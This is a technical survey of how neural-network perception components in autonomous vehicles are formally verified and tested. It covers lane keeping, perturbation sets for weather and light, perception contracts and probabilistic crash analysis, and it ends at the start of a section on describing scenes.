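# Formal verification and testing of perception components in autonomous vehicles

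## What a perception component does and why it is hard to check

A perception component is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that turns sensor data, mainly camera images, into estimates of the vehicle's surroundings, such as where the lane runs, how far away the next car is, and whether a pedestrian is ahead. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training on example images. The rest of the driving software acts on these estimates, so a component that works at noon but fails in fog can cause the car to leave the road even though nothing has broken. To find out beforehand whether a component will keep working when light, weather, viewpoint or scene content changes, engineers can try to prove that it will (formal verification) or run it on many examples and check the results (testing).

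### The driving loop

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides driving software into four modules. Sensing collects data, perception extracts facts from it, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. A camera-based lane keeper, which only has to keep the car in its lane, is about the simplest case that contains all the difficulties.

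Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, built one in CARLA, an open-source simulator that renders streets as a camera would record them and computes how a car moves through them. Their lane is 3.5 m wide and their car 2.164 m, mirrors included, which leaves 0.668 m on either side when the car is centred. The camera produces colour images of 640 × 480 pixels, and the software issues a steering command five times a second. At their speed of 20 mph, the car travels about 1.8 m between commands.

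At any instant the car has a true state: its distance from the lane centre and the direction in which it points. That state, together with the road, the light and the weather, determines the image, which for this camera is a list of 921,600 numbers. The network computes from those numbers an estimate of the state, say "0.2 m right of centre". The controller, which is ordinary code, converts the estimate into a steering angle. The car moves, and the camera takes the next image from wherever the car now is. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe the same loop of sensor, perception, controller and vehicle dynamics, and note that lane-keeping assistants already on the road resemble it. (Ghalan and colleagues in fact used an end-to-end network, which goes straight from pixels to steering with no separate estimate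 in between. The loop is otherwise the same.)

The output steers the car and so changes the next input, which engineers call a closed loop. This loop determines which errors matter. Suppose low sun shifts every estimate by 0.4 m, making a centred car appear 0.4 m left of centre. The controller steers right until the estimate is zero, and the car settles 0.4 m right of the true centre with 0.27 m to spare. An error of the same size that changes sign with every frame would largely cancel out. Counting wrong estimates on separate images cannot distinguish these two cases.

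### Networks, proofs and tests

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) writes a small network of this kind as σ(θ₂ · σ(θ₁ · x)), where x is the image, θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two layers and σ is the nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on labelled images come close to the labels, without a programmer ever specifying that a lane marking is a bright stripe.

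Neural networks can't be tested adequately by checking that the tests have run every line of code, as is common for ordinary software. The code only multiplies and adds, and the weights determine the network's behaviour. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the networks it tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

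*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a formal verifier as taking a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returning yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. The paper also counts some simulation-based searches as formal verification. A narrower definition is more useful for perception because it separates proof from testing. In this narrower sense, formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and applies an oracle, a rule that decides whether each output was correct. It gives no certainty about untested inputs. For example, fog can take any thickness between none and opaque, but tests can cover only finitely many thicknesses.

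A proof is useful only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. A sound verifier may still answer "unknown". The annual competition for these tools penalizes wrong answers far more heavily than "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none and a wrong answer lost 150. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs and reports that a property holds if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, whereas the car's computer rounds, so a property that holds by a very small margin in exact arithmetic may fail in the running network.

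The "stated set" needs a name too. A semantic variation is a change in an image that has a meaning in the world, such as fog, low sun or a moved camera. A perturbation set is the mathematically defined set of images over which the property has to hold. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, give a convenient notation. Let T(x; c) be the image x after a change of strength c, for instance a rotation by c degrees, and let C be the range of strengths. A steering network f is then safe around x, with tolerance t, if

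|f(T(x; c)) − f(x)| ≤ t for every c in C.

The variations that belong in C depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of road, weather, light and traffic in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself. A lane keeper whose ODD excludes night needs no proof that it works at night, but it does need a way to detect that night has fallen.

### Three obstacles

The first difficulty is that nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues asked how to specify a module that tells humans from other objects. They gave no formula and proposed specifying the whole vehicle instead, for example by the minimum distance it keeps from any object. Simpler concepts are also hard to define in pixels. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) concerns a network from Audi that computes the car's next waypoint.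 The engineers wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but found it practically impossible to express "the road bends to the right" as constraints on pixels. They instead trained a second network to recognise bends, so the proof is only as reliable as that network.

Lane keeping is one of the easier perception tasks to specify. Mitra and colleagues observe that it is unrealistic to specify lane markings by pixel colour, but easy to require that the estimated distance to the lane centre lie within some margin of the true distance. The true distance is not in the image, so it has to come from a simulator or, at greater cost, from an instrumented car.

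Images also have very many dimensions. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, count 256^(1000×600×3) possible colour images of 1000 × 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Nearly all of these are random noise that no camera on a road will record. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, describe natural images as a thin, crumpled surface inside this space. Testers cannot try every image on that surface, and there is no equation for it that a formal proof could use.

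Larger networks are also harder to verify. A ReLU either passes its input or blocks it, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and an exact proof has to account for every pattern that the perturbation set can reach. According to Pei and colleagues, a leading exact verifier called Reluplex had handled only networks with five inputs and about three hundred neurons as of 2017. The largest network in the 2026 competition's benchmarks is an image classifier with 138 million weights and about 150,000 inputs, though its inclusion means only that tools attempted to verify it, not that they succeeded. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

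Researchers disagree about the main obstacle to formal verification. Mitra and colleagues argue that most realistic, state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters, are simply too large to verify formally. Ghalan and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now describing the disturbance rather than solving the verification problem. However, they kept their own networks small, at between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, so that a verifier could handle them. Their claim is convincing for a component that its developers are free to shrink, but it does not apply to a large network that a manufacturer has already chosen for other reasons.

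### Why pixel noise is a poor model of weather

Most work on verifying image networks has used one perturbation set, a ball of pixel noise. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the ball of radius ε around an image x₀ contains every image x with

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The property is that the network's output stays the same, or nearly so, across the ball. It is attractive because it can be stated without the missing specification of what a pedestrian looks like. If ε is so small that a person cannot see the change, the correct output cannot have changed either.

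Weather can change an image a lot, and the argument fails when ε is large. Suppose that at noon the asphalt has brightness 0.6 and the lane marking 0.9, and that at night they fall to 0.2 and 0.4. To contain the night image, the ball needs a radius of at least 0.5. But at a radius of 0.15, marking and asphalt can both have brightness 0.75, which makes the marking invisible. At 0.3 the two can swap values, so the ball contains an image with the marking painted half a metre to the left, for which the correct estimate is different. A network that reads lane markings properly must therefore violate the property, and a verifier that correctly reports the violation does not tell the engineer whether the network works at night.

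If the ball is shrunk to ε = 0.01, the property may well hold, but the proof would then cover sensor noise and not the night image, which lies fifty times further out. Ghalan and colleagues point out that the large ball also contains images no camera can form. Durand and colleagues add that the ball ignores the constraints that relate the pixels of a real image to one another, so the verifier computes bounds on the output that are too loose to prove anything.

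The Audi work shows the extreme case in practice. When the engineers let every pixel take any value in its range, the verifier always produced counterexamples, including images without any texture, and experts rejected them as too far from anything a car would meet. Running the solver for longer would not have helped, because the counterexamples were genuine and the problem was that the input set included unrealistic images.

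Unlike noise, darkness changes an image's pixels together and from a single cause. If one number describes how dark the scene is, the perturbation set is a curve rather than a solid region in 921,600 dimensions, and the lane marking stays in the same place in every image on that curve.

### From pixel noise to light, weather and viewpoint

The first tools to attack driving networks with recognisable changes to images were testing tools that appeared in 2017. DeepXplore changes an image step by step to make several networks trained for the same task disagree about it. This removes the need for a human judge, because if one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. In its best-known example, a steering network correctly turns left on one image but turns right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

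DeepTest followed within months. Tian and colleagues applied nine changes, including brightness, contrast, rotation, blur, fog and rain, to recorded road images and fed the results to three networks from a public steering contest run by Udacity, an online school. Their test oracle assumed that the correct steering angle should hardly change when only the weather does. They reported thousands of errors. On images that broke this rule, the mean squared steering error was 0.41, against 0.035 on the corresponding originals. They recognized that rotating an image by 30 degrees may change the correct angle, so they reported bugs only for changes that should not affect it. The fog and rain came from Photoshop filters, and the tests compared steering angles on recorded images without letting the networks drive. The results showed that the networks were fragile but did not include an estimate of how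 often a car would leave the road.

Late in 2017 Pei and colleagues presented VeriVis, a tool that comes closer to proving how a vision system handles the same kind of change. A rotation can take infinitely many angles, but pixel values are whole numbers, so nearby angles often produce the same picture. For a 299 × 299 image and rotations between −2 and 2 degrees, at most 95,496 angles need checking, and VeriVis checks them all. Across twelve properties and fifteen vision systems, it verified about 31.7% of the test images on average and found violations for the rest. Each guarantee covers only one photograph and one simple change. Moving shadows, or several changes at once, would require checking far more cases.

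In the same year, Dreossi and colleagues studied the closed loop, using an automatic emergency brake that relied on an image classifier. They searched only for misclassifications that lead to a collision, a kind of search that engineers call falsification. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) set out the programme for this line of work, which was to choose meaningful modifications instead of pixel changes and judge them by their effect on the whole system. The toolkit in *VERIFAI* (2019) implemented much of that programme. The stated reason was that a formal specification for perception alone is "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write.

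The networks in this early work are small and old, but researchers still use its approach of starting from a physical cause and deriving the set of images from it. By 2026, Ghalan and colleagues were computing limits on steering error across whole ranges of fog, darkness and low sun, and Durand and colleagues were proving properties of sign and runway classifiers under camera movement, for scenes that are mostly flat.

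An engineer therefore has to work in a fixed order. The first step is to state the requirement that a proof or test will check. The second is to define the variation, such as fog or low sun, as a perturbation set that contains little else. If the network and the set are small enough, the engineer can then try to prove that the network meets the requirement. Otherwise, the engineer searches for failures in a simulator. A search that finds none means little until the engineer has measured how much of the ODD it covered, and only then is it possible to judge whether the evidence is sufficient for road use. Later steps don't correct earlier mistakes. For example, a proof over the wrong set of images can be valid even though the car's behavior in fog remains untested.

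## Stating what the vision model must get right

A requirement for a perception component pairs a set of images with a condition that the output must meet for each one. Verifiers need this condition to know what to prove, and testers need it to judge whether an output is correct. Engineers write the condition in several ways, which differ mainly in where the correct answer comes from and which errors they fail to catch.

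### Comparing the estimate with the truth

The most direct condition is an error bound, |ŝ − s| ≤ r, where s is the true state, ŝ is the network's estimate and r is the largest acceptable error. For a lane-keeping system, s might be the distance from the lane centre and r might be 0.3 m. A simulator provides s automatically, and engineers can use the size of each error to rank failures and track improvement.

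The error bound r is hard to choose. The images don't determine it, and the same value must apply at every position, although an error of 0.3 m matters far more at the edge of the lane than in the middle. Mitra and colleagues note that a uniform bound works when conditions hardly change but becomes too restrictive as they vary more. The bound also applies to each frame separately, so it doesn't distinguish a steady error from one that cancels out across frames.

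Object detectors return boxes. A box is usually scored by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover, and a score of at least 0.5 is commonly accepted. The score is easy to compute and works for any kind of object, but it is calculated from pixels, and driving safely requires knowing distances in metres.

In an invented but ordinary example, a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels is mounted 1.5 m above a flat road. The distance to a point on the road is then 1,200 m divided by the number of pixels between that point and the horizon. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 60 m away is about 23 pixels tall, with feet 20 pixels below the horizon. If the detector puts the bottom of the box 5 pixels too high, its overlap with the true box is still 0.78, which passes comfortably, but software that computes distance from the bottom edge places the pedestrian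 at 80 m. If the bottom edge is 5 pixels too low, the overlap is 0.82 and the computed distance is 48 m. The first error delays braking and the second causes early braking, although their overlap scores are almost equal.

### Requirements that need no ground truth

Labels are expensive outside a simulator. A metamorphic relation avoids the need for them by stating how the output should respond when the input changes in a known way. Tian and colleagues, for example, required the steering angle to stay nearly constant when they added fog or rain to a recorded image. Other relations require the output to change. Mirroring an image of a symmetrical road should reverse the steering angle, and moving a simulated camera 0.5 m to the right should raise the estimated offset by 0.5 m.

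With such a relation, testers can use any unlabelled image as a test. But the relation only checks that the network's answers are consistent. A network that outputs "straight ahead" for every image satisfies the weather relation, and so does one that places every lane centre 0.4 m too far left. Someone also has to judge that the change to the image is harmless. Light fog leaves the correct steering angle unchanged, but if the fog is thick enough to hide the road, a network that gives the same confident answer as before has no basis for it in the image.

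We can measure how much change to an image is harmless by testing people. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change doesn't affect a human's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either. To measure visible change on the same scale for frost, blur and brightness, they use visual information fidelity (VIF), an image-quality measure that equals 1 when the changed image is as good as the original. The visual change Δ is 1 − VIF, or zero if people can't see the change or if it improves the image.

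The first requirement, correctness-preservation, is that the network's accuracy on all changed images with Δ ≤ t_c is at least its accuracy on the originals. The second, prediction-preservation, is that on changed images with Δ ≤ t_p, the network gives the same answer as on the original image at least as often as it does when the change is minimal. Prediction-preservation needs no labels on the test images, so it is a metamorphic relation with a measured limit on the change.

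The thresholds t_c and t_p come from experiments with about 2,000 people. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose "car" or "not car", and five people judged each image. Each threshold is the visual change at which human performance drops by a statistically significant amount. For frost on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, t_c was 0.84 and t_p was 0.91. For frost on the much smaller images in CIFAR-10, both were 0.61. The thresholds therefore apply only to one task and one kind of image, and a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own camera and roads. Hu and colleagues consider the experiment cheap compared with labelling a training set.

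This is a better-founded way to set the range than picking a fog thickness by eye, but it has weaknesses. Correctness-preservation only compares accuracy on the changed images with accuracy on the originals, so in one of the paper's illustrations a network passes despite getting only a third of each set right. The statistical check is also oddly strict. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with a standard error of 0.61, and failed because the check requires 95% confidence that there is no loss at all. A network with zero true loss would fail about 95% of the time, however many images the tester used. Finally, the human-referenced requirement places no demand on the network where people perform badly, such as in low sun, when drivers miss pedestrians.

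All of these conditions concern single images or pairs of images. A detector that finds a pedestrian, loses her for half a second and finds her again may score well on average, yet the planner may already have released the brake. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) is a notation for requirements on a whole stream of detections. A typical formula is

If the vision model classifies an object as a pedestrian with confidence above 0.7 in any frame, it must continue to classify that object as a pedestrian, with confidence above 0.6, through the next five frames. In temporal logic, this requirement is written as: □x. ∀i in x: [class(x, i) = pedestrian ∧ conf(x, i) > 0.7] → □y. [x ≤ y ≤ x + 5 → class(y, i) = pedestrian ∧ conf(y, i) > 0.6].

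The formula requires that whenever the detector labels an object i as a pedestrian with confidence above 0.7 in a frame x, it keeps labelling that object as a pedestrian, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames, or one second at five frames a second. A program can check the formula on a recorded drive without ground-truth labels.

TQTL formulas can refer to objects, classes, confidences and times. Its successor, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), adds operations on regions of the image, so a formula can also require a pedestrian's box to overlap its position in the previous frame. Both logics catch flickering and jumping detections that are missed when box overlap is measured on each frame separately. But a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the formula above, because the formula's "if" part is never true. A pedestrian who walks out of view after three frames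 also violates the formula, even if the detector made no mistake, so engineers need to write exceptions for objects near the edge of the image.

### Deriving the requirement from the vehicle's safety

The proposal by Seshia and colleagues to specify the whole vehicle leaves open what the network itself must achieve. Researchers have therefore tried to determine how accurate the network's estimate must be for the car to stay in its lane. An early example, *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), bounded the network's output for a given amount of error in the input image, then computed every state that the vehicle could reach with an estimate that far off. Wang and colleagues tested the two steps separately, and the network in the perception test only classified handwritten digits as odd or even.

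Working backwards from the vehicle gives a more useful requirement, as a simplified lane keeper shows. Let y be the car's true offset to the right of the lane centre and e the error in the estimate, so that the software receives y + e. Suppose that each control step moves the car back by half the estimated offset. (The factor is invented, and real steering also involves the car's heading.) The next offset is

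y − 0.5(y + e) = 0.5(y − e).

The car described earlier has 0.668 m to spare on each side. Its next offset stays within that limit exactly when e lies between y − 1.336 and y + 1.336. At the lane centre, the car can therefore tolerate an error of 1.336 m either way. At the right-hand limit it can tolerate 2.004 m in one direction but only 0.668 m in the other, where the error makes the car appear further left than it is. A uniform error bound would have to be 0.668 m everywhere. If e stays in the allowed range at every step, a car that starts within the limit never leaves it, however long it drives. (For a network that outputs steering directly, Ghalan and colleagues compute a limit on the steering error from the lane width in a similar spirit.)

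A relation of this kind between the true state s and the estimated state s_est is called a perception contract, written M(s, s_est). It must meet two conditions, conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the network's estimates satisfy M in every state and environment under consideration. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe when M replaces the network, so that the estimate at each step can be any value M allows. The correctness proof doesn't involve images, so engineers can use older methods from control theory and programming.

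Conformance is harder to verify because the tools that compete in VNN-COMP prove relations between a network's input and its output, and neither contains the true state. Mitra and colleagues conclude that these tools can't verify a perception contract. Engineers have to check conformance on data instead.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built such a contract for a simulated electric vehicle with LaneNet, an open-source lane detector. They divided the car's possible states into cells by offset and heading. In each cell they compared LaneNet's estimates with the true values and fitted a linear function to the estimates, which captures any systematic bias. An optimiser then found the largest circle around the fitted value in which no estimate would make the car's tracking error (a combination of offset and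 heading error) grow. The circles together form M. As a further check, they inserted M into the controller's C code and used CBMC, a verifier for C programs, to prove that the tracking error never grows.

They then measured the share of LaneNet's estimates that fell inside the circles. With the finest division, into 160 cells, this share exceeded 90% in several cells. Each cell had at least 300 test images, enough to say with 90% confidence that the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. The share was lower when the images included roads with two, four and six lanes than when all the roads had two lanes.

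The score was also close to zero around the centre of the lane, where the car is safest. A perfectly centred car has no tracking error, so almost any mistake in the estimate increases the error and violates a contract that forbids any increase. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, the problem at the centre disappeared. Scores remained low for a car far to one side and pointing further out, which really is in danger. A low score can therefore mean that the safety condition was too strict, so engineers need to examine the condition before blaming the network.

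### Shrinking the environment until the proof holds

Sometimes no contract is both loose enough for the network's errors and tight enough for safety. The engineer can then look for a smaller set of conditions in which one exists. Li, Yang and colleagues automated this search in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) and applied it to an aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft follows a 3° slope from 2.3 km out and must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. A neural network finds marked points on the runway in each image, and ordinary geometry turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. According to Li and colleagues, this perception software is well beyond what neural network verifiers can handle.

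The algorithm starts with the full range of conditions, samples states and conditions, and fits a contract that covers a chosen share of the estimates. It then computes every state the aircraft could reach under that contract. If all of these states lie inside the boxes, the proof is complete. If at some moment they all lie outside, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If only some lie outside, it splits the set of starting positions, removes conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and fits a new contract. It always keeps one nominal condition in which the landing is known to work.

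The conditions were the brightness of the ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway, from about −6° to 34°. After twelve rounds, the algorithm had found a contract that covered 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates and had proved that the aircraft lands safely under it. The algorithm had excluded most conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It had also excluded nearly normal brightness, 0.95 to 1.1, when the sun was at about 14° to 23°, because glare washed out the runway. At those sun angles it kept ambient light from 0.4 to 0.6, where the sun made up for the weak ambient light. An engineer testing light and sun angle separately could easily have missed both effects.

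Li and colleagues then flew the simulated aircraft with the real perception software. All 30 landings under the accepted conditions were safe, and 8 of 10 under the removed conditions were unsafe. Results were similar for a drone flying through gates in fog and poor light. All 20 flights inside the accepted conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside them failed.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm separates good conditions from bad ones, but they don't prove that the aircraft lands safely. The theorem guarantees safety only if every estimate satisfies the contract. During the 30 safe landings, 410 of the 30,000 estimates did not (about 14 per landing), and one aircraft left the region computed in the proof, though it stayed within the safety limits. The evidence that the aircraft is safe with this network therefore comes from the simulated landings, and 30 successes in 30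 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

Engineers can also derive the requirement without looking at the network. Mitra and colleagues start from a model of the controller and the vehicle in which perception may return any estimate. An algorithm then computes which sequences of estimates keep the vehicle safe. The result is the weakest possible assumption, meaning that every network whose outputs keep the vehicle safe satisfies it. They applied the method to an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway.

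This assumption doesn't depend on data from any particular network, so engineers could give it to a supplier as a specification before training begins. It can also serve as a monitor while the vehicle is moving. The true state isn't available then, so the method can restrict the assumption to sequences of estimates alone. However, the derivation doesn't show whether any real network can meet the assumption, whereas engineers fit a contract to a network that already exists.

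### Treating perception errors as probabilities

A contract classifies each estimate as allowed or forbidden, but real networks are occasionally wrong, and one wrong frame rarely causes a crash. A probabilistic analysis replaces the network with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each output in each true situation. Each row is a true situation and each column is an output, so dividing a row by its total gives the probabilities of the outputs in that situation. Combined with the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, these probabilities form a Markov model, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A program called a model checker then computes the probability of reaching a crash.

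The following example uses invented numbers. A car approaches a stationary obstacle through a far, a middle and a near zone, with one camera frame in each. It brakes in a zone only if the detector reports the obstacle there, and it has to brake in at least two zones to stop in time. Tests with 100 images per zone gave these rows:

| True situation | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in far zone | 50 | 50 |
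| Obstacle in middle zone | 80 | 20 |
| Obstacle in near zone | 90 | 10 |

The model checker works backwards from the end. A car that has braked once before entering the near zone crashes if the detector misses, which has probability 0.1. A car that has not braked by then is certain to crash. A car that enters the middle zone without having braked therefore crashes with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. If it has already braked once, the probability is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The probability of a crash from the start is therefore 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.15.

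That figure is inexact because 100 images give only an estimate of a probability. The 95% confidence intervals for the three detection rates are about 0.40 to 0.60, 0.71 to 0.87 and 0.82 to 0.95. The crash probability is 0.27 with the lowest rates and 0.07 with the highest. A model that uses such ranges in place of exact probabilities is called an interval Markov decision process. "Decision" refers to choices that have no known probability, such as where exactly in a zone the car is, and the model checker uses the worst case for each.

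Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out a second source of error. A zone covers many distances, and the detector works better at the near end than at the far end, so an interval for the zone's average may be too optimistic for part of the zone. They fit a smooth curve of detection rate against distance to all the data, and widen each zone's interval by the amount the curve changes within that zone. Narrow zones need little widening but contain few images, so their intervals start out wide. If the curve changes at least as much within each zone as the true detection rate does, the computed range contains the true safety probability with a confidence the engineer chooses in advance.

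Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on an emergency brake in the CARLA simulator, with a version of the YOLO11 detector and a parked red Toyota as the obstacle. To build the model, they drove towards the car 500 times at a constant 6 m/s and recorded 181,000 detector outputs. They then tested the brake 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. It failed to prevent a crash 330 times, which puts the true collision rate between 62% and 70%. The range from their method contained the true rate for every zone width they tried. Without the widening step it did so only for narrow zones, and a model built from single estimated probabilities never did. The method is meant to predict the crash rate correctly, so it can succeed even though the brake was clearly unfit for use. It is less precise for wide zones, where they describe its ranges as quite conservative.

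These models also treat each detection as independent of the last, as in the three-zone example, but real fog persists from one frame to the next. Suppose that half of all drives take place in clear air, with detection rates of 0.9, 1 and 1, and half in fog, with rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. The average rates are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so the confusion matrix is the same as before. But the car never crashes in clear air and crashes 48% of the time in fog, which makes 24% overall instead of 15%. Even a million test images would only narrow the intervals around the wrong crash rate. Making the weather part of the state, with its own rows in the matrix, fixes this because the model can then keep the fog in place for the whole drive.

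### When the data do not represent the road

Contracts and confusion matrices both come from samples, so any guarantee built on them applies only to the mixture of states and conditions that produced the samples. In the landing study, the same contract covered 92.4% of the estimates from the states and conditions that Li and colleagues sampled for fitting, and 98.6% of those from simulated landings. Coverage rose in this case, but a different mixture could lower it. Li and colleagues state that their guarantees make sense only if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as those in the sample. Hsieh and colleagues warn that the share of conforming estimates is not the probability that the vehicle is safe.

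An average can also hide failure in an entire condition. If low sun makes up 10% of the sampled images, a contract that covers 90% of the estimates may cover none of those made in low sun. An evening commuter driving west would then be outside the contract for the entire journey. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring conformance separately for each combination of light and sun angle. This works for two conditions, but ten would produce far more combinations to test. The method also can't reveal problems caused by anything missing from the simulator, such as sun reflecting off a wet runway.

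Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address the change of environment. They build an interval model from data in one environment and compute a lower limit on the probability of safety. Then they collect new data, including the true states, in the environment where the vehicle will operate. For each state, they use Bayesian statistics to compute how likely the true error probabilities are, given the new data, to lie inside the model's intervals. The result is a level of confidence that the old model still applies, and a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe if it does.

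They tested this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target, with random noise in place of a camera and network. In four fresh data sets from the original environment, the confidence that the model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where they had added a constant error to the estimates, the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The confidence was 0 in all ten, so the check detected every case in which the old guarantee no longer held.

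Those figures are medians over all the states, however. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the lowest value is unreliable when a state has few new observations, but up to half of the states can lie below the median, and the dangerous ones may be among them. The ten changed environments were also extreme. They left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the model, and these shifts may well include gradual changes, such as lane markings that wear away over several winters.

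## Describing light, weather and scene content formally

Engineers can describe a range of conditions as a set or as a distribution. A set contains every condition that may occur and supports claims about all of them. A distribution also gives the frequency of each condition, which supports claims about probability.

Suppose a lane keeper has to estimate its offset to within 0.3 m whatever the height of the sun. Let k be the sun's altitude in degrees, s the true offset and ŝ(k) the estimate. For the set B of altitudes from 0 to 50, the requirement is

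|ŝ(k) − s| ≤ 0.3 for every k in B.

For a distribution D over the same altitudes, it might be

P(|ŝ(k) − s| ≤ 0.3) ≥ 0.99 for k drawn from D.

Now suppose the network fails only when the sun's altitude is between 4° and 5°. One image with the sun at 4.5° refutes the set claim. Whether the distribution claim holds depends on D. If all altitudes are equally likely, the network fails 2% of the time. The figure might be 10% for someone who drives home at sunset every day, and it is zero for a van that only runs around midday.

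A distribution determines the set of conditions it can produce, but different distributions can produce the same set. Even "equally likely" is ambiguous. If visibility in fog ranges from 50 m to 1 km, sampling visibility evenly puts 5% of the tests below 100 m. Sampling fog density evenly puts 53% of them below 100 m, because density is inversely proportional to visibility.

The choice also limits the kind of evidence an engineer can get. Mitra and colleagues' survey lists statistical guarantees for methods that sample from a random environment. Model checking gives guarantees without probabilities when the environment may behave in any way within a specified set. These guarantees don't depend on estimates of how likely different weather is, but a combination of conditions that occurs once a decade can make the proof fail just as common conditions can.

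### Formulas for changing an image

The simplest perturbation sets start from one image x₀ and change it by a formula G. If k is a short list of strengths and B is a box, meaning an allowed interval for each strength, the set is

{ G(x₀, k) : k in B }.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, use this definition for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. The ball of pixel noise fits it too, but needs a separate strength for each of the lane-keeping camera's 921,600 numbers. Brightness b and contrast c need only two:

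G(x₀; b, c)ᵢ = clip((1 + c)·x₀ᵢ + b),

where "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

In the earlier example, the asphalt has brightness 0.6 and the lane marking 0.9. Lowering only the brightness, with b = −0.4, gives 0.2 and 0.5, which are still 0.3 apart. Lowering only the contrast, with c = −0.5, gives 0.3 and 0.45, which halves the difference. With b = −0.2 and c = −1/3, the values become 0.2 and 0.4, the same night values that earlier required a noise ball of radius 0.5.

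As long as c stays above −1, the marking never becomes darker than the asphalt, so this set contains no image with the marking painted somewhere else. The marking can still disappear, though. At b = 0.4 and c = 0, both pixels clip to 1, as in an overexposed photograph. If B includes such values, no network can meet the requirement.

Verifiers can handle clipping because clip(z) equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). Mohapatra and colleagues can therefore write G as extra layers in front of the network. The combined network takes k as its input, so the verifier works with two numbers instead of an image.

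Fog needs another formula because it hides distant objects more than near ones. Light from a surface weakens on its way to the camera (attenuation), and the fog scatters daylight into the camera's view (airlight). For a pixel that shows something dᵢ metres away, the usual model is

G(x₀; β)ᵢ = x₀ᵢ·e^(−β·dᵢ) + A·(1 − e^(−β·dᵢ)),

where β is the density of the fog and A is the brightness of the fog itself. Visibility is about 3/β metres. With β = 0.03, or 100 m of visibility, and A = 0.8, the same two surfaces look like this:

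| | Share of light that arrives | Marking | Asphalt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Fog, 10 m away | 0.741 | 0.874 | 0.652 | 0.222 |
| Fog, 50 m away | 0.223 | 0.822 | 0.755 | 0.067 |

The brightness and contrast formula can reproduce the foggy row at 10 m (b = 0.21, c = −0.26) or the one at 50 m (b = 0.62, c = −0.78), but no single pair of values reproduces both. The engineer therefore needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows, which a simulator can supply. In a photograph of a flat road, the camera geometry from the pedestrian example gives the distance to the road surface (a point 10 m away is 120 pixels below the horizon, and one 50 m away is 24), but it gives the wrong distance for the side of a truck.

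Because the single parameter β controls every pixel, the set of foggy images is a curve, as it was for darkness. Letting the fog density vary separately at each distance would add images with thick fog at 10 m and clear air at 50 m. The formula assumes uniform fog in daylight. At night, a car's headlights brighten the fog just in front of it, so A is no longer constant.

### Describing the scene instead of the picture

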